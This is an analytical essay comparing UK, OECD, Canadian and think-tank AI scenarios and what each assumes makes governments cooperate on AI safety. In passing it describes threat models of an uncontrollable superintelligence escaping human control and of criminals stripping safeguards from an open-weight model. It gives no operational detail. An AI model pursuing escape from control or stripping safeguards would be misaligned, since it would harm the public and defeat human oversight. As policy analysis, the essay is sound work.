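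GO-Science inferred that suspicion of authoritarian states would limit agreement to like-minded countries. This has largely held for practical work, as the network of institutes has no Chinese member, but China did sign the general statements at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi. The scenario also assumes that democracies would agree with each other more easily than with other blocs. Suspicion of authoritarian states doesn't explain why democracies split in Paris, where France and India signed the statement along with China while Britain and the United States did not.

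In the October 2023 UK government paper's version of the Knife Edge scenario, early collaboration on safety gives way to a race once a much more general system appears. Real events followed a very similar order. Governments set up institutes and companies made commitments, and then the United States, the leading AI power, loosened its requirements and cited its rivals as the reason. But this happened in early 2025 without the scenario's trigger, since no system had yet appeared that most experts accepted as artificial general intelligence. Reasoning models had improved quickly in the preceding months, and DeepSeek added to the sense of a race, though its R1 model can't have caused Trump to revoke Biden's order. He had promised the repeal during his campaign, and he revoked the order on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. The full report's alternative ending, in which talks drag on because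 nobody knows how to make the new systems safe, fits the technical situation better, since the institutes were still working out how to test models reliably.

The remaining combination, in "AI Disappoints", is slow progress, worsening climate change and moderate harm. Progress didn't slow, so the claim that a slowdown makes agreement easier is untested. The scenario's turning point is an "AI bust" in 2025, when investors withdraw so fast that they cause a brief financial crisis. In reality, they put in more money that year than ever before. The climate part has been partly tested, with poor results. 2024 was the hottest year on record, and in January 2025 Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement for a second time. GO-Science placed the new willingness to cooperate late in the decade, so it could still appear. But worsening climate damage clearly doesn't produce cooperation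 by itself when the government of a large emitter doesn't want it.

### Elections, export controls and summit hosts

In her foreword to the replacement scenarios, the government's chief scientific adviser, Professor Dame Angela McLean, cites "a new geopolitical landscape" among the changes since 2023 (quoted in Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). A large part of that new landscape came from an American election, but the full 2023 report treats elections only as targets for AI disinformation, not as events that can change a country's foreign policy. In none of its five narratives does a leading state abandon an agreement because new people have taken office. GO-Science came closest when it noted that the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and rejoined, but it didn't mention that a different president made each decision.

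This is a strange omission. The rule against new British policy did not exclude a change of government abroad, and it was already known in 2023 that Americans would vote in November 2024. GO-Science may have wanted to avoid speculating about an ally's politics in an official document. It could still have included the possibility without naming anyone, by having one of the leading AI powers withdraw from international work on safety halfway through the decade. Departments would then have had a reason to ask which of their plans depended on American goodwill.

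The election doesn't explain everything. Biden's officials built most of the chip controls, and China was already outside the practical work on testing while he was president. A different winner might well have signed in Paris and still kept the most advanced chips from China. A new party in government also doesn't always change policy. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier AI but had not done so by July 2025. They also describe Britain's international leverage as limited, because it lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight. Britain convened the Bletchley summit but had few means of holding other countries to what they had agreed there.

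Export controls got slightly more attention than elections. The October 2023 paper listed limits on hardware trade as a factor, but in the full report export controls appear only in the "global dissonance" wildcard, even though the American ones were already a year old. In the five narratives, chips run short because of conflict or high demand, and no government withholds them, so they don't show a government tightening controls to hold back a rival and later relaxing them in exchange for money or minerals, as the United States did in 2025. Such a deal can improve relations between two countries without improving AI safety, and may even speed up a race by giving the country that is behind better chips.

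Summit hosts also mattered more than the scenarios allowed for. Britain called its meeting a safety summit. France held an "action" summit and used it to attract investment, while India chose "impact" and put access for poorer countries near the top of the agenda. Both priorities were reasonable and probably helped bring in countries with little interest in frontier risks. But the companies' safety frameworks were due in time for Paris, and a summit with other priorities was a poor place to ask which companies had published one and how good the frameworks were.

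## How other governments' scenarios treat cooperation

GO-Science gave cooperation an axis in 2023 and kept one in 2026. Three other official exercises, two by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and one by Canada, have no such axis. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, assumed global governance in its first set and excluded geopolitics from its second. Canada's scenarios are about security and present cooperation mainly as something governments should do once they have seen the dangers. Canada's set explains the most about why rival governments would agree, though much of the explanation is in the footnotes.

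### The OECD's governance scenarios of October 2024

On 15 and 16 October 2024, the OECD's Global Strategy Group, where member countries discuss the organisation's long-term direction, considered how the world might govern AI. Canada and Greece chaired the meeting. According to the OECD (2024), it focused on emerging and developing economies, and non-members, business and trade unions joined the first part. An OECD expert group on AI futures had identified more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy priorities in its first year, and the OECD (2025) describes the group's scenarios as a key input to the meeting.

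The OECD (2024) built its four scenarios on a two-by-two grid, like the standard exercise in GO-Science's toolkit. One dimension is safety and responsibility, and the other is inclusion and access. In the ideal scenario, the global governance system delivers trustworthy AI that benefits everyone. In two others it pursues one aim at the expense of the other, and in the worst it achieves neither. The published description gives no year for the scenarios and doesn't explain what would lead to one rather than another.

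All four scenarios include a global governance system, and the grid shows how well it works. They therefore all assume some cooperation, presumably the most in the ideal scenario. Delegates could discuss shifts in power between countries, which were a theme in every scenario. But the grid does not include a world where a leading power refuses to take part, as the United States did in Paris four months later.

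GO-Science left largely benign futures out of its 2023 scenarios, whereas a two-by-two grid always produces one if both axes run from bad to good. This suits the OECD, whose members were discussing what the organisation itself should do about AI and could work back from an ideal. The grid is much less suitable for stress-testing, because a proposal to improve global governance can't fail in a scenario defined by the success of global governance.

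The OECD's two dimensions capture a tension between summits, since the companies' promises at Seoul were about severe risks and the Delhi declaration was largely about access. But governments can also trade one aim for the other. A country with no frontier developers might accept strict safety rules in return for guaranteed access to the best models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep the right to civil nuclear technology. Such a bargain over AI would give governments a reason to cooperate, and it would matter to many of the countries the OECD invited.

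### Canada's security scenarios of March 2025

The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held its exercise on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Ontario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the scenarios under their own names in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), so the report isn't a statement of Canadian policy.

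They vary three things about AI in 2030: how capable it is (five levels), whether people can control it (two options), and how many organisations have the leading systems (three options). From the 30 possible combinations, they choose five that bring out security risks they think governments have neglected. Three of the five involve superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks.

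| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Who has the leading systems | What countries should cooperate on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable | Companies in many countries | Misuse and autonomous weapons |
| Precarious Precipice | Just short of general intelligence | Many companies and states | Arms races, dangerous models and limits on adoption |
| Hypercompetition | Controllable superintelligence | Two or more companies or states | Preventing a war between them |
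| Hyperpower | Controllable superintelligence | One company or state | Making sure it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Nobody is in control | Preventing anyone from building it |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota list geopolitics among other variables, which they mostly leave out of the scenarios or assume without discussion. They invite readers to try different values for these variables. They list international cooperation among the recommended responses. This is almost the opposite of GO-Science's approach.

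In the Canadian scenarios, the need for cooperation grows with AI capability. GO-Science's experts associated high capability with low cooperation. Together, these views imply that countries will find it hardest to cooperate when they most need to. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they did not limit their recommendations to what is politically feasible now. As a result, their recommendations are much more specific about what an agreement should do than about why the United States and China would sign it.

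Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their recommendations into two groups. "No regrets" actions, such as building a shared understanding of AI risks with rival powers, would help in most or all of the scenarios. "Necessary bets" prevent the worst outcome in one particular scenario. One example is an international ability to stop anyone from creating superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it. GO-Science's 2023 report simply calls stronger international collaboration low regret, while the Canadian recommendations separate talking to a rival about risks from enforcing a worldwide ban, which is a very different commitment. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would start on both kinds of action now, because they think the most dangerous systems could arrive within a year or two.

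None of Canada's five main scenarios has strong international cooperation already in place, so they can't show its drawbacks or how it might fail. GO-Science's 2023 scenarios have the same problem.

### Why rivals might agree

Precarious Precipice gives the first reason. A country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind its competitors, while one that adopts it too quickly becomes dependent on systems that may fail and hands too many decisions to them. Because its competitors face the same choice, no government can safely slow down alone, even if they would all prefer a slower pace. Each therefore has a reason to want a joint limit, but also a reason to break it once the others are complying, which is why Cass-Beggs and da Mota want monitoring and verification.

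A footnote describes a variant where governments go further. They decide that general intelligence is too dangerous to permit until someone can show that it is controllable and secure, and they manage to ban it everywhere. According to the paper, such a ban would be hard to maintain, but a world that managed it could be highly prosperous and much less precarious.

In the Canadian variant the agreement slows AI progress, whereas in GO-Science's AI Disappoints slow progress may make agreement easier. By 2030 the two worlds could look very similar, with modest AI and fairly cooperative governments, but they call for different policies. A breakthrough could end cooperation that depends on slow progress, but if the agreement is what keeps progress slow, a breakthrough is more likely to happen after the agreement has failed.

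In Hypercompetition, the United States and China each control a superintelligence, and fear of retaliation gives both a reason to avoid conflict. Neither can be confident of defeating the other without serious damage to itself. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think the result could be a stable balance, especially if the systems give both governments accurate advice about what they would gain from peace. The most dangerous period is early in the race, before the balance settles, when one side might misjudge its lead. Workshop participants also worried about this, and said that export controls would be necessary but would need careful handling to avoid making tensions worse.

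The part about accurate advice is less convincing than the part about retaliation, because a government would have to trust its own system and believe that its rival had received similar advice and would follow it. Even then, the two countries would have avoided a war but not necessarily agreed on any standards. An analyst would have to decide whether that counts as cooperation, though it might raise the score on GO-Science's 2023 axis, which includes less conflict in its definition.

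The most cooperative future in the Canadian report is a version of Hyperpower in which several governments jointly control the only superintelligence through an international organisation. It gets one line in a list of variants, and the reasoning is in another footnote. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue there that constitutional checks might not stop a faction that controlled both the superintelligence and the army. An organisation made up of rival military powers might do better, because each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to take over. They argue that even citizens of established democracies might be safer under this arrangement, provided that no small international group could capture the organisation.

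The agreement probably has to come while every government still thinks it might lose the race, because a country that already has a decisive lead has little reason to share it. The threat of retaliation also has to remain believable. The report says that anyone who controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who doesn't, in which case a member that seized sole control would have nothing to fear from the others' armies. The organisation would therefore need some way to keep physical control divided. Participants discussing a version in which the United States had the only superintelligence also raised the possibility that the leading country might pretend to destroy its system under an agreement and keep using it in secret.

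In these scenarios, dominance by one power doesn't cause cooperation, but it can produce some of the same results. That power could use its AI system to stop everyone else from building one, creating something like a universal ban without any agreement.

### Whether a catastrophe would come in time

Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect that policies that now seem impossible could suddenly become acceptable once politicians and the public understand how large and close the risks are. They cite the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as events that suddenly changed what was politically feasible. These examples are reasonable evidence that a shock can change policy fast, but weaker evidence that it brings rivals together, since many governments restricted exports of medical supplies during the pandemic and the invasion united Western countries against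 Russia.

In Rogue ASI, governments have no chance to learn from a catastrophe and then cooperate. The more cautious companies lose to reckless ones, and once a system can outthink humanity, it is most likely too late to stop it. The proposed response is therefore an agreement made beforehand that binds at least the leading AI powers. A shock could help bring about cooperation only if it frightened governments but left them in control. The Canadian set has no scenario built around such an accident, even though the argument about political feasibility seems to depend on one.

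The report also recommends that, if the leading powers won't cooperate yet, other governments prepare agreements those powers could join later. Canada could do this without a frontier AI company or the leverage to make the United States or China sign.

The participants also did not assume that an ally's superintelligence would be good for Canada. For the version in which only the United States had one, their suggestions included diplomatic and economic sanctions on whoever controlled it. Those who discussed rival American and Chinese systems listed the risk that the leading countries would annex territory. The workshop took place while President Trump was imposing tariffs on Canadian goods and saying that Canada should become the 51st state, which may have influenced the discussion. Some participants still described a Chinese monopoly as "the worst thing that could possibly happen".

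### Two sets built around the pace of AI

The four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), differ in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, not in the level of international cooperation. The paper says that geopolitical fragmentation, one of several outside influences it mentions, might slow AI by limiting access to computing power, data and skilled people, or might lead governments to invest heavily at home. It treats the direction and size of the effect as uncertain, and refers readers to the 2024 governance scenarios for more detail.

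Here geopolitics affects the technology, whereas Canada's scenarios mostly follow the technology's effect on geopolitics. American chip controls suggest that both happen, because concern about China's use of AI led to the controls, which then made chips scarce for Chinese developers. An official who used only the working paper could plan for fast or slow progress but would need another source for the politics.

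In *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues also organise their scenarios by the speed of progress, along with how concentrated AI development is. They work for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and like GO-Science they used morphological analysis. But they could include new laws and institutions in their scenarios and say which governments were responsible, and they gave them more than one ending. One scenario, The Plateau, shows two quite different ways for countries to start cooperating.

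In the first part of the story, AI companies run short of good training data, and their agents remain unreliable. A trade war between the United States and China continues, but by late 2026 officials no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race fades. Countries worried about terrorists using AI are meanwhile moving towards a voluntary biosecurity framework through the OECD. In the ending called A Bright Winter, progress stays slow, and emerging international protocols help make the biological supply chain more secure.

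Slow technological progress removes an obstacle to cooperation in this scenario, much as GO-Science suggested in AI Disappoints. But governments agree because they fear bioterrorism, and their agreement is limited and leaves their trade dispute unsettled.

In the other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, an American company releases a capable open-weight model with safeguards against malicious changes. A research collective breaks the safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use the resulting models to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. Leading blocs at first tend to ignore attacks on their rivals. Then hackers compromise thousands of American servers, and the authorities cause billions of dollars in damage by shutting down the infected machines. The United States, the EU and China hastily pass matching laws against publishing any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>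 operations. That limit is less than a tenth of the computation used to train the largest public models in the story by mid-2026.

Özcan and colleagues explain how harm leads to agreement in more detail than any scenario in GO-Science's 2023 set. In GO-Science's "Wild West" scenario, misuse keeps governments too busy to make long-term rules. Özcan and colleagues agree that governments are slow to help one another, but they think a large enough attack would quickly produce a narrow law. Such a law is easier to agree on than most because each government can pass it at home and others can see whether a banned model has appeared online. Broader cooperation does worse in the same ending, and the latest AI summit attracts mostly Western countries.

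The scenario doesn't explain in any detail why China joins in after an attack on American servers. Perhaps Chinese companies have suffered too, or the Chinese government dislikes software it can't control. Without such a reason, it is clearer why America would want the law than why both countries would pass the same one.

### Assumed causes compared

| Exercise | Horizon | Role of cooperation | Where it appears | Assumed cause |
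|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, governance scenarios, 2024 | Not stated | Background assumption | The ideal scenario | None given |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, Canada, 2025 | 2030 | Recommended response | A ban on general intelligence, in a variant of Precarious Precipice | Fear of a shared catastrophe |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, Canada, 2025 | 2030 | Recommended response | Joint control of one superintelligence, in a variant of Hyperpower | Fear of dominance by one power |
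| Hobbs and colleagues, OECD, 2026 | 2030 | Outside influence on AI progress | Not varied | None given |
| Özcan and colleagues, A Bright Winter, 2025 | 2029 | Result of events | Protocols on biosecurity | Slow technology and fear of bioterrorism |
| Özcan and colleagues, Decentralised Mayhem, 2025 | 2029 | Result of events | Matching laws on open-weight models | Shared catastrophe |

When a scenario includes a cause for cooperation, it nearly always involves fear. Governments cooperate because something has gone wrong or because they see that it might. Slow technology helps in A Bright Winter but isn't enough without the worry about terrorism. Alignment between allies is not the main cause in any row of the table, although NATO and the EU build up their joint cyber defences in Decentralised Mayhem. None of the agreements in the table results from a change of government.

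The laws in Decentralised Mayhem follow an attack, while Canada's ban has to come before the systems exist. The difference in timing probably follows from how much damage each scenario involves. People can recover from a wave of hacking and legislate afterwards, but they may not recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

The position of each commissioning body could explain some of the other differences. The OECD works by agreement among its members and had invited many other countries to its 2024 meeting. Circulating a scenario in which a named member wrecks global governance would have been awkward, and it was easier to offer a choice between two aims that nobody opposes. Canada has no frontier developer to regulate at home and depends on decisions made in the United States and China, so its officials have good reason to see cooperation as their main protection. Britain is in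 a similar position, but GO-Science wanted scenarios for testing domestic policy, so it treated cooperation as an outside condition.

The writers' commitments may explain how the scenarios treat cooperation as much as the governments' interests do. Cass-Beggs runs a programme that CIGI created to advance international governance of AI. Where the report discusses joint control of a superintelligence or a binding agreement between AI powers, its footnotes cite earlier papers in which he and his colleagues proposed such arrangements. A different think tank working with the same Canadian officials might have recommended closer alignment with the United States or more spending on defence. The subject of each exercise also matters. Hobbs and colleagues set out to describe AI capabilities, so they had little reason to write about treaties.

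Neither the United States nor China commissioned any of these exercises. The governments and organisations that did would mostly have to persuade one or both of those countries to join an agreement. Officials in Washington or Beijing would have to consider what their country would give up by signing, and none of these scenarios covers that in any detail.

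## How far cooperation varies in the UK's 2026 scenarios

GO-Science kept international cooperation as a critical uncertainty when it replaced its scenarios in June 2026. One of the five new scenarios, Augmented Growth, scores 5 for cooperation, the highest possible score. The other four score 3 or less, as all five did in 2023. Most of what is new about cooperation in the 2026 set therefore depends on Augmented Growth and on what a score of 5 means.

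### What a 1 and a 5 mean

GO-Science has separated out labour displacement and renamed geopolitics. It now also calls safety "security" and level of use "adoption". It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six uncertainties.

At 1 on the cooperation scale, countries compete to build the most powerful and most militarised AI. Their rivalry divides the world and leads to conflict, and AI companies can't rely on their supply chains. At 5, countries still compete for strategic advantage and put AI into their armed forces, but agree on shared standards for governing it, and supply chains are fairly stable.

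This is a modest kind of cooperation. The top of the 2023 axis included less conflict, so two rivals that kept building AI weapons against each other would have struggled to reach it. In 2026 they could reach the top if they also agreed on common standards. GO-Science explains that the two ends of an axis mark the limits of what is plausible by 2030, and that even the top score for security allows for some malicious use. This is sensible, since officials would learn little from an implausible end point. But someone who glances at the chart and sees the top score for cooperation may well assume more harmony than the definition requires.

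The scale is also narrower than its new name, "global cooperation", suggests. It keeps cooperation on AI and two conditions that affect it, conflict and supply chains, but drops cooperation on other global problems, which the 2023 axis included.

GO-Science wants readers to interpret the scores relative to the present. Its evidence chapter describes AI governance as increasingly fragmented and global tensions as the highest since the aftermath of the Second World War. It also cites the Global Peace Index, which has fallen almost every year since 2014. But GO-Science doesn't score 2026 itself, so readers can't tell whether a 3 in 2030 would be an improvement or a further decline.

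### Cooperation in each scenario

| Scenario | Capability | Cooperation | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | **3** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | **2** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | **5** | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | **1** | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | **1** | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

At capability level 1, AI handles many digital tasks as well as people but falls short on open-ended work. At level 3, it matches an average person on most cognitive tasks, and at level 5, it outperforms experts on virtually all of them.

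Slow Burn has the second-highest cooperation score, 3, yet GO-Science doesn't describe any cooperation in it. The score seems to reflect the lack of a crisis more than any agreement between governments. In the scenario, the United States may be losing its lead, and governments increasingly use trade controls to deny rivals critical inputs. Armed forces rely on AI, including for drone warfare. States often attack one another's computer systems, but AI has made defences good enough to prevent serious escalation.

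In Open Frontier, the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres of influence. Export controls and conflict in East Asia limit the supply of computing power, and state cyberwarfare is worsening tensions. China has become the main supplier of AI outside the United States and Europe, and uses other countries' dependence on its systems to gain power over them. Western governments have rules for AI, but these have little effect on the leading Chinese systems. Attacks disrupt critical infrastructure, and AI-generated content has caused several international incidents.

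Augmented Growth is the only scenario with an international agreement on the safety of AI systems. Allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States), have established shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The EU and the Five Eyes together include 32 countries, a powerful group but a small part of the world. International baselines also exist, but countries only partly comply with them. Governments still fear losing their strategic advantage, compliance is hard to verify, and suspicion is growing that some nations are evading the rules. GO-Science doesn't say whether China has accepted any of these standards or baselines.

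Countries in this scenario also share red lines that keep humans involved in most military uses of AI. In 2030 these red lines mainly require what states already do in Slow Burn, a less cooperative scenario where no such agreement appears. They may matter most later, if armed forces come under pressure to remove people from decisions.

The heading for this scenario gives cooperation a 5 on the web page and in GO-Science's PDF, but the web page's written description of the chart puts it at "around 4". The web page's descriptions also put Slow Burn's security at around 5, although the heading gives it a 4. They put its labour displacement just above 0, on a scale that starts at 1. The descriptions look like rough readings of the charts, so the headings are the better guide.

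In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market. Many other countries depend on foreign technology for economic growth and defence. Access to the most advanced systems sometimes depends on a country's wider political alignment, which can limit its choices at home. Persistent trade imbalances also reduce Britain's leverage in negotiations.

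In Take-Off, the United States and China are in an arms race as tense as the Cold War. Rival "AI alliance" blocs have multiplied, and states take more risks because even a small lead might let one side disable the other's defences through cyberwarfare. Automated decisions could start or escalate a conflict by mistake. Export restrictions have reshaped the chip supply chain, and Britain, like other middle powers, has lost much of its influence.

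GO-Science adds an outlook to 2040 for each scenario, and cooperation does not improve in any of them. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, China or another adversary may overtake the United States. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the American government may further restrict access to its best systems. Even after Augmented Growth, dangerous systems could spread because the safety measures are hard to enforce worldwide.

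### Scenarios with the same capability

Two pairs of scenarios have the same capability and different levels of cooperation, but neither pair isolates the effect of cooperation. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, and cooperation is one point lower in Open Frontier, but access, security, adoption and labour displacement each differ by two points. Since cooperation is the smallest difference between the two scenarios, it would be odd to attribute Slow Burn's better security to it.

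The second pair, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, doesn't isolate the effect of cooperation on security, because access, adoption and labour displacement also change. From the first scenario to the second, cooperation falls by four points, from the top of the scale to the bottom, while security falls by only one. Access falls from 3 to 1, and GO-Science associates closed models with more safeguards, so concentrating AI in two companies may have made up for some of the safety lost when cooperation disappeared.

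To isolate the effect of cooperation, an official could write a variant of Augmented Growth that removes the allied standards and keeps the other five scores the same. This would give a much cleaner comparison. The resulting world might make little sense, for example if security couldn't stay at 5 without the standards, but that would also be useful to learn.

No scenario in the table combines the highest capability with cooperation above 1. Take-Off is the only one where AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, so a department can test policies for that kind of AI only in an arms race. GO-Science couldn't show every combination of six uncertainties in five scenarios, but this gap matters more than most because anyone working towards an agreement on very powerful AI is trying to reach the world that is missing.

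GO-Science's 2026 set still improves on its 2023 set, in which cooperation scored above 2 only where AI had disappointed. In at least one 2026 scenario, Augmented Growth, AI is powerful enough to transform the economy and a large group of countries works together on its safety. The scenario's capability score is middling, but its AI systems write all code and complete tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer.

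The two scenarios with the least labour displacement score 3 and 5 for cooperation, while the two with the most both score 1. GO-Science doesn't claim that either causes the other, and the evidence tables linking the uncertainties have no entry connecting these two. The pattern may be a side effect of choosing five combinations out of many, but it limits what users can explore. In Transformation Economy, Britain loses tax revenue as people lose their jobs, while profits flow to American companies. The Treasury might want to know whether an international agreement on taxing those profits would help, but no scenario combines mass unemployment with enough cooperation to make such an agreement likely.

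### Three components in one score

The cooperation score combines agreement on AI, conflict and supply chains. Separating them shows how differently two scenarios can arrive at similar numbers.

| Scenario | Score | Agreement on AI | Conflict | Supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | None described | Frequent cyberattacks without serious escalation | More trade controls |
| Open Frontier | 2 | Western rules have little effect on Chinese systems | Fighting in East Asia, escalating cyberwarfare | Conflict and export controls limit computing power |
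| Augmented Growth | 5 | Allied standards, with partial compliance internationally | Continuing rivalry | No disruption described |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | None described | None described | Heavy dependence on foreign technology |
| Take-Off | 1 | Rival AI alliances | Arms race with a risk of accidental war | Export restrictions have reshaped them |

Transformation Economy's score of 1 is hard to reconcile with its description. A 1 requires a militarised rivalry that causes conflict, along with disrupted supply chains, and the scenario's cooperation paragraph includes neither. Open Frontier scores 2, although its divided world, regional conflict and shortage of computing power almost exactly match the definition of a 1. Someone who had only the scale and the two paragraphs would probably rank the scenarios in the opposite order.

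GO-Science may have reasoned, fairly, that a country which gives others access to its AI only if they follow its foreign policy is not cooperating with them. But the dependence in Transformation Economy is also reflected in distribution and model access, the axis that covers how far a few companies and countries control frontier AI, where the scenario also scores 1. According to the report's glossary, axes should be "independent of each other". If dependence lowers both scores, the six scores together contain less information than they appear to.

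GO-Science also doesn't explain how it combines the three components into one number. It could have scored each from 1 to 5, with 5 as the most cooperative, and averaged them. A world with a working AI treaty (5), a war in East Asia (1) and patchy chip supplies (3) would then score 3. A world with no treaty (1), little conflict (4) and steady supplies (4) would also score 3, even though a diplomat would prefer the first world and a company buying chips would prefer the second.

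The score also does not distinguish cooperation within a bloc from cooperation between blocs. In Take-Off, the American government gives its Five Eyes partners limited access to the leading systems several months after it gets them and several months before the public does. Take-Off scores 1 despite this close cooperation among allies on the most valuable technology in the world. Augmented Growth scores 5 largely because allies have agreed on standards. Its better relations between blocs presumably explain part of the difference, but those relations are also the weakest part of the agreement, with partial compliance and growing suspicion.

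British officials who use the scenarios need to read the description of each one and shouldn't rank them by their cooperation scores. A plan that depends on early access to American models might survive for a while in Take-Off, which has a low score, while a plan that depends on Chinese developers following international safety rules could fail in Augmented Growth, which has a high one.

### The 2023 and 2026 scores compared

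An annex to the 2026 report matches each new scenario with the most similar old one. The cooperation scores compare as follows.

| 2023 scenario | Score | 2026 scenario | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 3 | Slow Burn | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2 | Open Frontier | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | Transformation Economy | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 2 | Take-Off | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 | Augmented Growth (a new scenario in its place) | 5 |

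The average rises from 1.8 in 2023 to 2.4 in 2026, entirely because of Augmented Growth. The other four 2026 scenarios average 1.75, slightly less than the whole 2023 set, and the median is 2 in both years. GO-Science added one cooperative scenario rather than becoming more optimistic about cooperation in general.

GO-Science added Augmented Growth to give a fairer picture of AI's opportunities as well as its risks. With this more positive future included, the highest cooperation score rose from 3 to 5, which supports the suspicion that the 2023 rule against benign futures had also kept out cooperative ones. Strong cooperation now appears only alongside an economic boom, stable employment and the best security score in the set. Officials can use Augmented Growth to examine compliance problems, which they couldn't do with the 2023 scenarios, but no scenario shows a world where countries cooperate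 closely and things still go badly.

The annex records only one change in cooperation score, a fall from 2 to 1 when Advanced AI on a Knife Edge became Take-Off. GO-Science attributes the fall to the new importance of the AI race in that story. Take-Off also absorbed themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI, which already scored 1. The two 2023 scenarios were the only ones that year with the highest capability, so merging them removed the little variation in cooperation at that level. It also removed the only story in which governments made progress together on safety and then got stuck. Take-Off has no earlier period of collaboration, which is a loss because real governments had been through something like one since Bletchley.

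For the other three pairs, the scores stayed the same but the reasons for them changed. The earlier scenario AI Disappoints scored 3 because countries were becoming more willing to work together. Slow Burn also scores 3, although that willingness has gone and there are more trade controls. The "Wild West" scored 2 because blocs with different values couldn't agree on long-term rules, whereas Open Frontier scores 2 with a conflict serious enough to slow AI progress. AI Disrupts the Workforce scored 1 for a fierce race between adversaries, and Transformation Economy scores 1 for dependence on two American companies.

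Part of the explanation could be that the scale changed. If the top of the scale now requires less cooperation and the starting point is worse, the same score can correspond to a less cooperative world. That would fit Slow Burn and Open Frontier quite well, but it wouldn't explain Transformation Economy, where the new text is calmer than the old text.

The cooperation scores in GO-Science's annex match those in the scenario headings, but the headings are a better source for comparing other scores because the annex is incomplete. The annex lists Slow Burn's access score as 2, while the heading lists it as 3. The annex also omits several changes, including drops in capability from 4 to 3 and in safety from 5 to 4 when AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy.

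### Universal standards as a shock

GO-Science suggests that officials also test their plans against shocks, which it divides into failed policies, trends that stop, and unexpected events. Its example of an unexpected event is that everyone supports the same safety standards for the AI industry. The 2023 report used the same example, but one of the 2026 scenarios already includes standards shared by allies, so the shock is now that every country supports them rather than that they exist.

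Augmented Growth has the highest cooperation score available, but universal support for standards would go beyond it. The guidance describes shocks as events with low probability and high impact. By treating universal support as a shock, GO-Science implies that full cooperation is unlikely, although it gives no probabilities for the scenarios themselves.

Across its 2026 scenarios, GO-Science expects global competition to continue, with spheres of influence led by the United States and China. It expects countries outside the frontier to depend on their access to technology, partnerships and ability to operate in a fragmented system. In 2023 it named stronger international collaboration as a low-regret priority for government. The 2026 findings contain no such recommendation, and GO-Science says they aren't meant to prescribe policy. Even so, a department that reads them will think more about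 how to cope with fragmentation than about how to reduce it.

The shock of universal standards is still worth running, particularly on a plan to attract AI companies with lighter regulation. Augmented Growth tests such a plan, which no 2023 scenario did, but only for the most capable systems. Universal standards would be a harder test because no country could offer companies lighter rules, so Britain would have to compete on something else, such as skills, energy or research.

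### How the health department changed the axis

GO-Science designed the scenarios for all policy areas and encourages departments to adapt them. In its worked example, the Department of Health and Social Care used them to examine the future of the health and care system. The department assumed AI would be highly capable and asked how Britain would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It then reinterpreted the other uncertainties for its own purposes and tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others.

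In GO-Science's account of the exercise, global cooperation became a question of whether Britain builds or buys its AI, and how much influence it has over international standards. Influence over standards is about cooperation, but building or buying is about self-sufficiency, and the two don't always go together. Britain could buy nearly all its medical AI from an ally under a generous long-term agreement, or build its own because nobody would sell to it. It would be cooperating more in the first case but building more in the second, so it isn't obvious which end of the original scale either case belongs to.

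The change makes sense for a health department. Hospitals need to know whether a diagnostic system will still work if a foreign supplier withdraws it, and they have little to do with an arms race. The new definition also fits the Transformation Economy scenario better than GO-Science's does, because foreign dependence is the main problem there. But the department's access heading already includes the dependencies that come with AI infrastructure, and its adoption heading includes whether Britain becomes locked in to particular platforms. Dependence therefore appears under three headings, while cooperation in the ordinary sense, such as sharing evidence about which medical systems are safe, has largely dropped out.

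The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off for the exercise because it wanted futures with advanced AI. This ruled out the two scenarios where progress slows, which were the only ones with cooperation scores of 2 and 3, and left one 5 and two 1s. The department could compare a world of allied standards with two that have almost none, but it had no scenario in between, where countries agree on some medical uses of AI but still argue about most other uses.

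## What brings cooperation about in the UK's 2026 scenarios

In one sentence, GO-Science attributes the safety agreement in Augmented Growth, its most cooperative 2026 scenario, to earlier malfunctions and malicious use, which "have mobilised international cooperation". An annex on how the six critical uncertainties affect one another repeats that insecure AI could lead governments to cooperate, but also gives reasons to expect the opposite, mainly that powerful AI sets off arms races. Together, the annex and the scenario narratives imply a theory of what makes governments cooperate, but GO-Science never states it.

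### The links between cooperation and the other uncertainties

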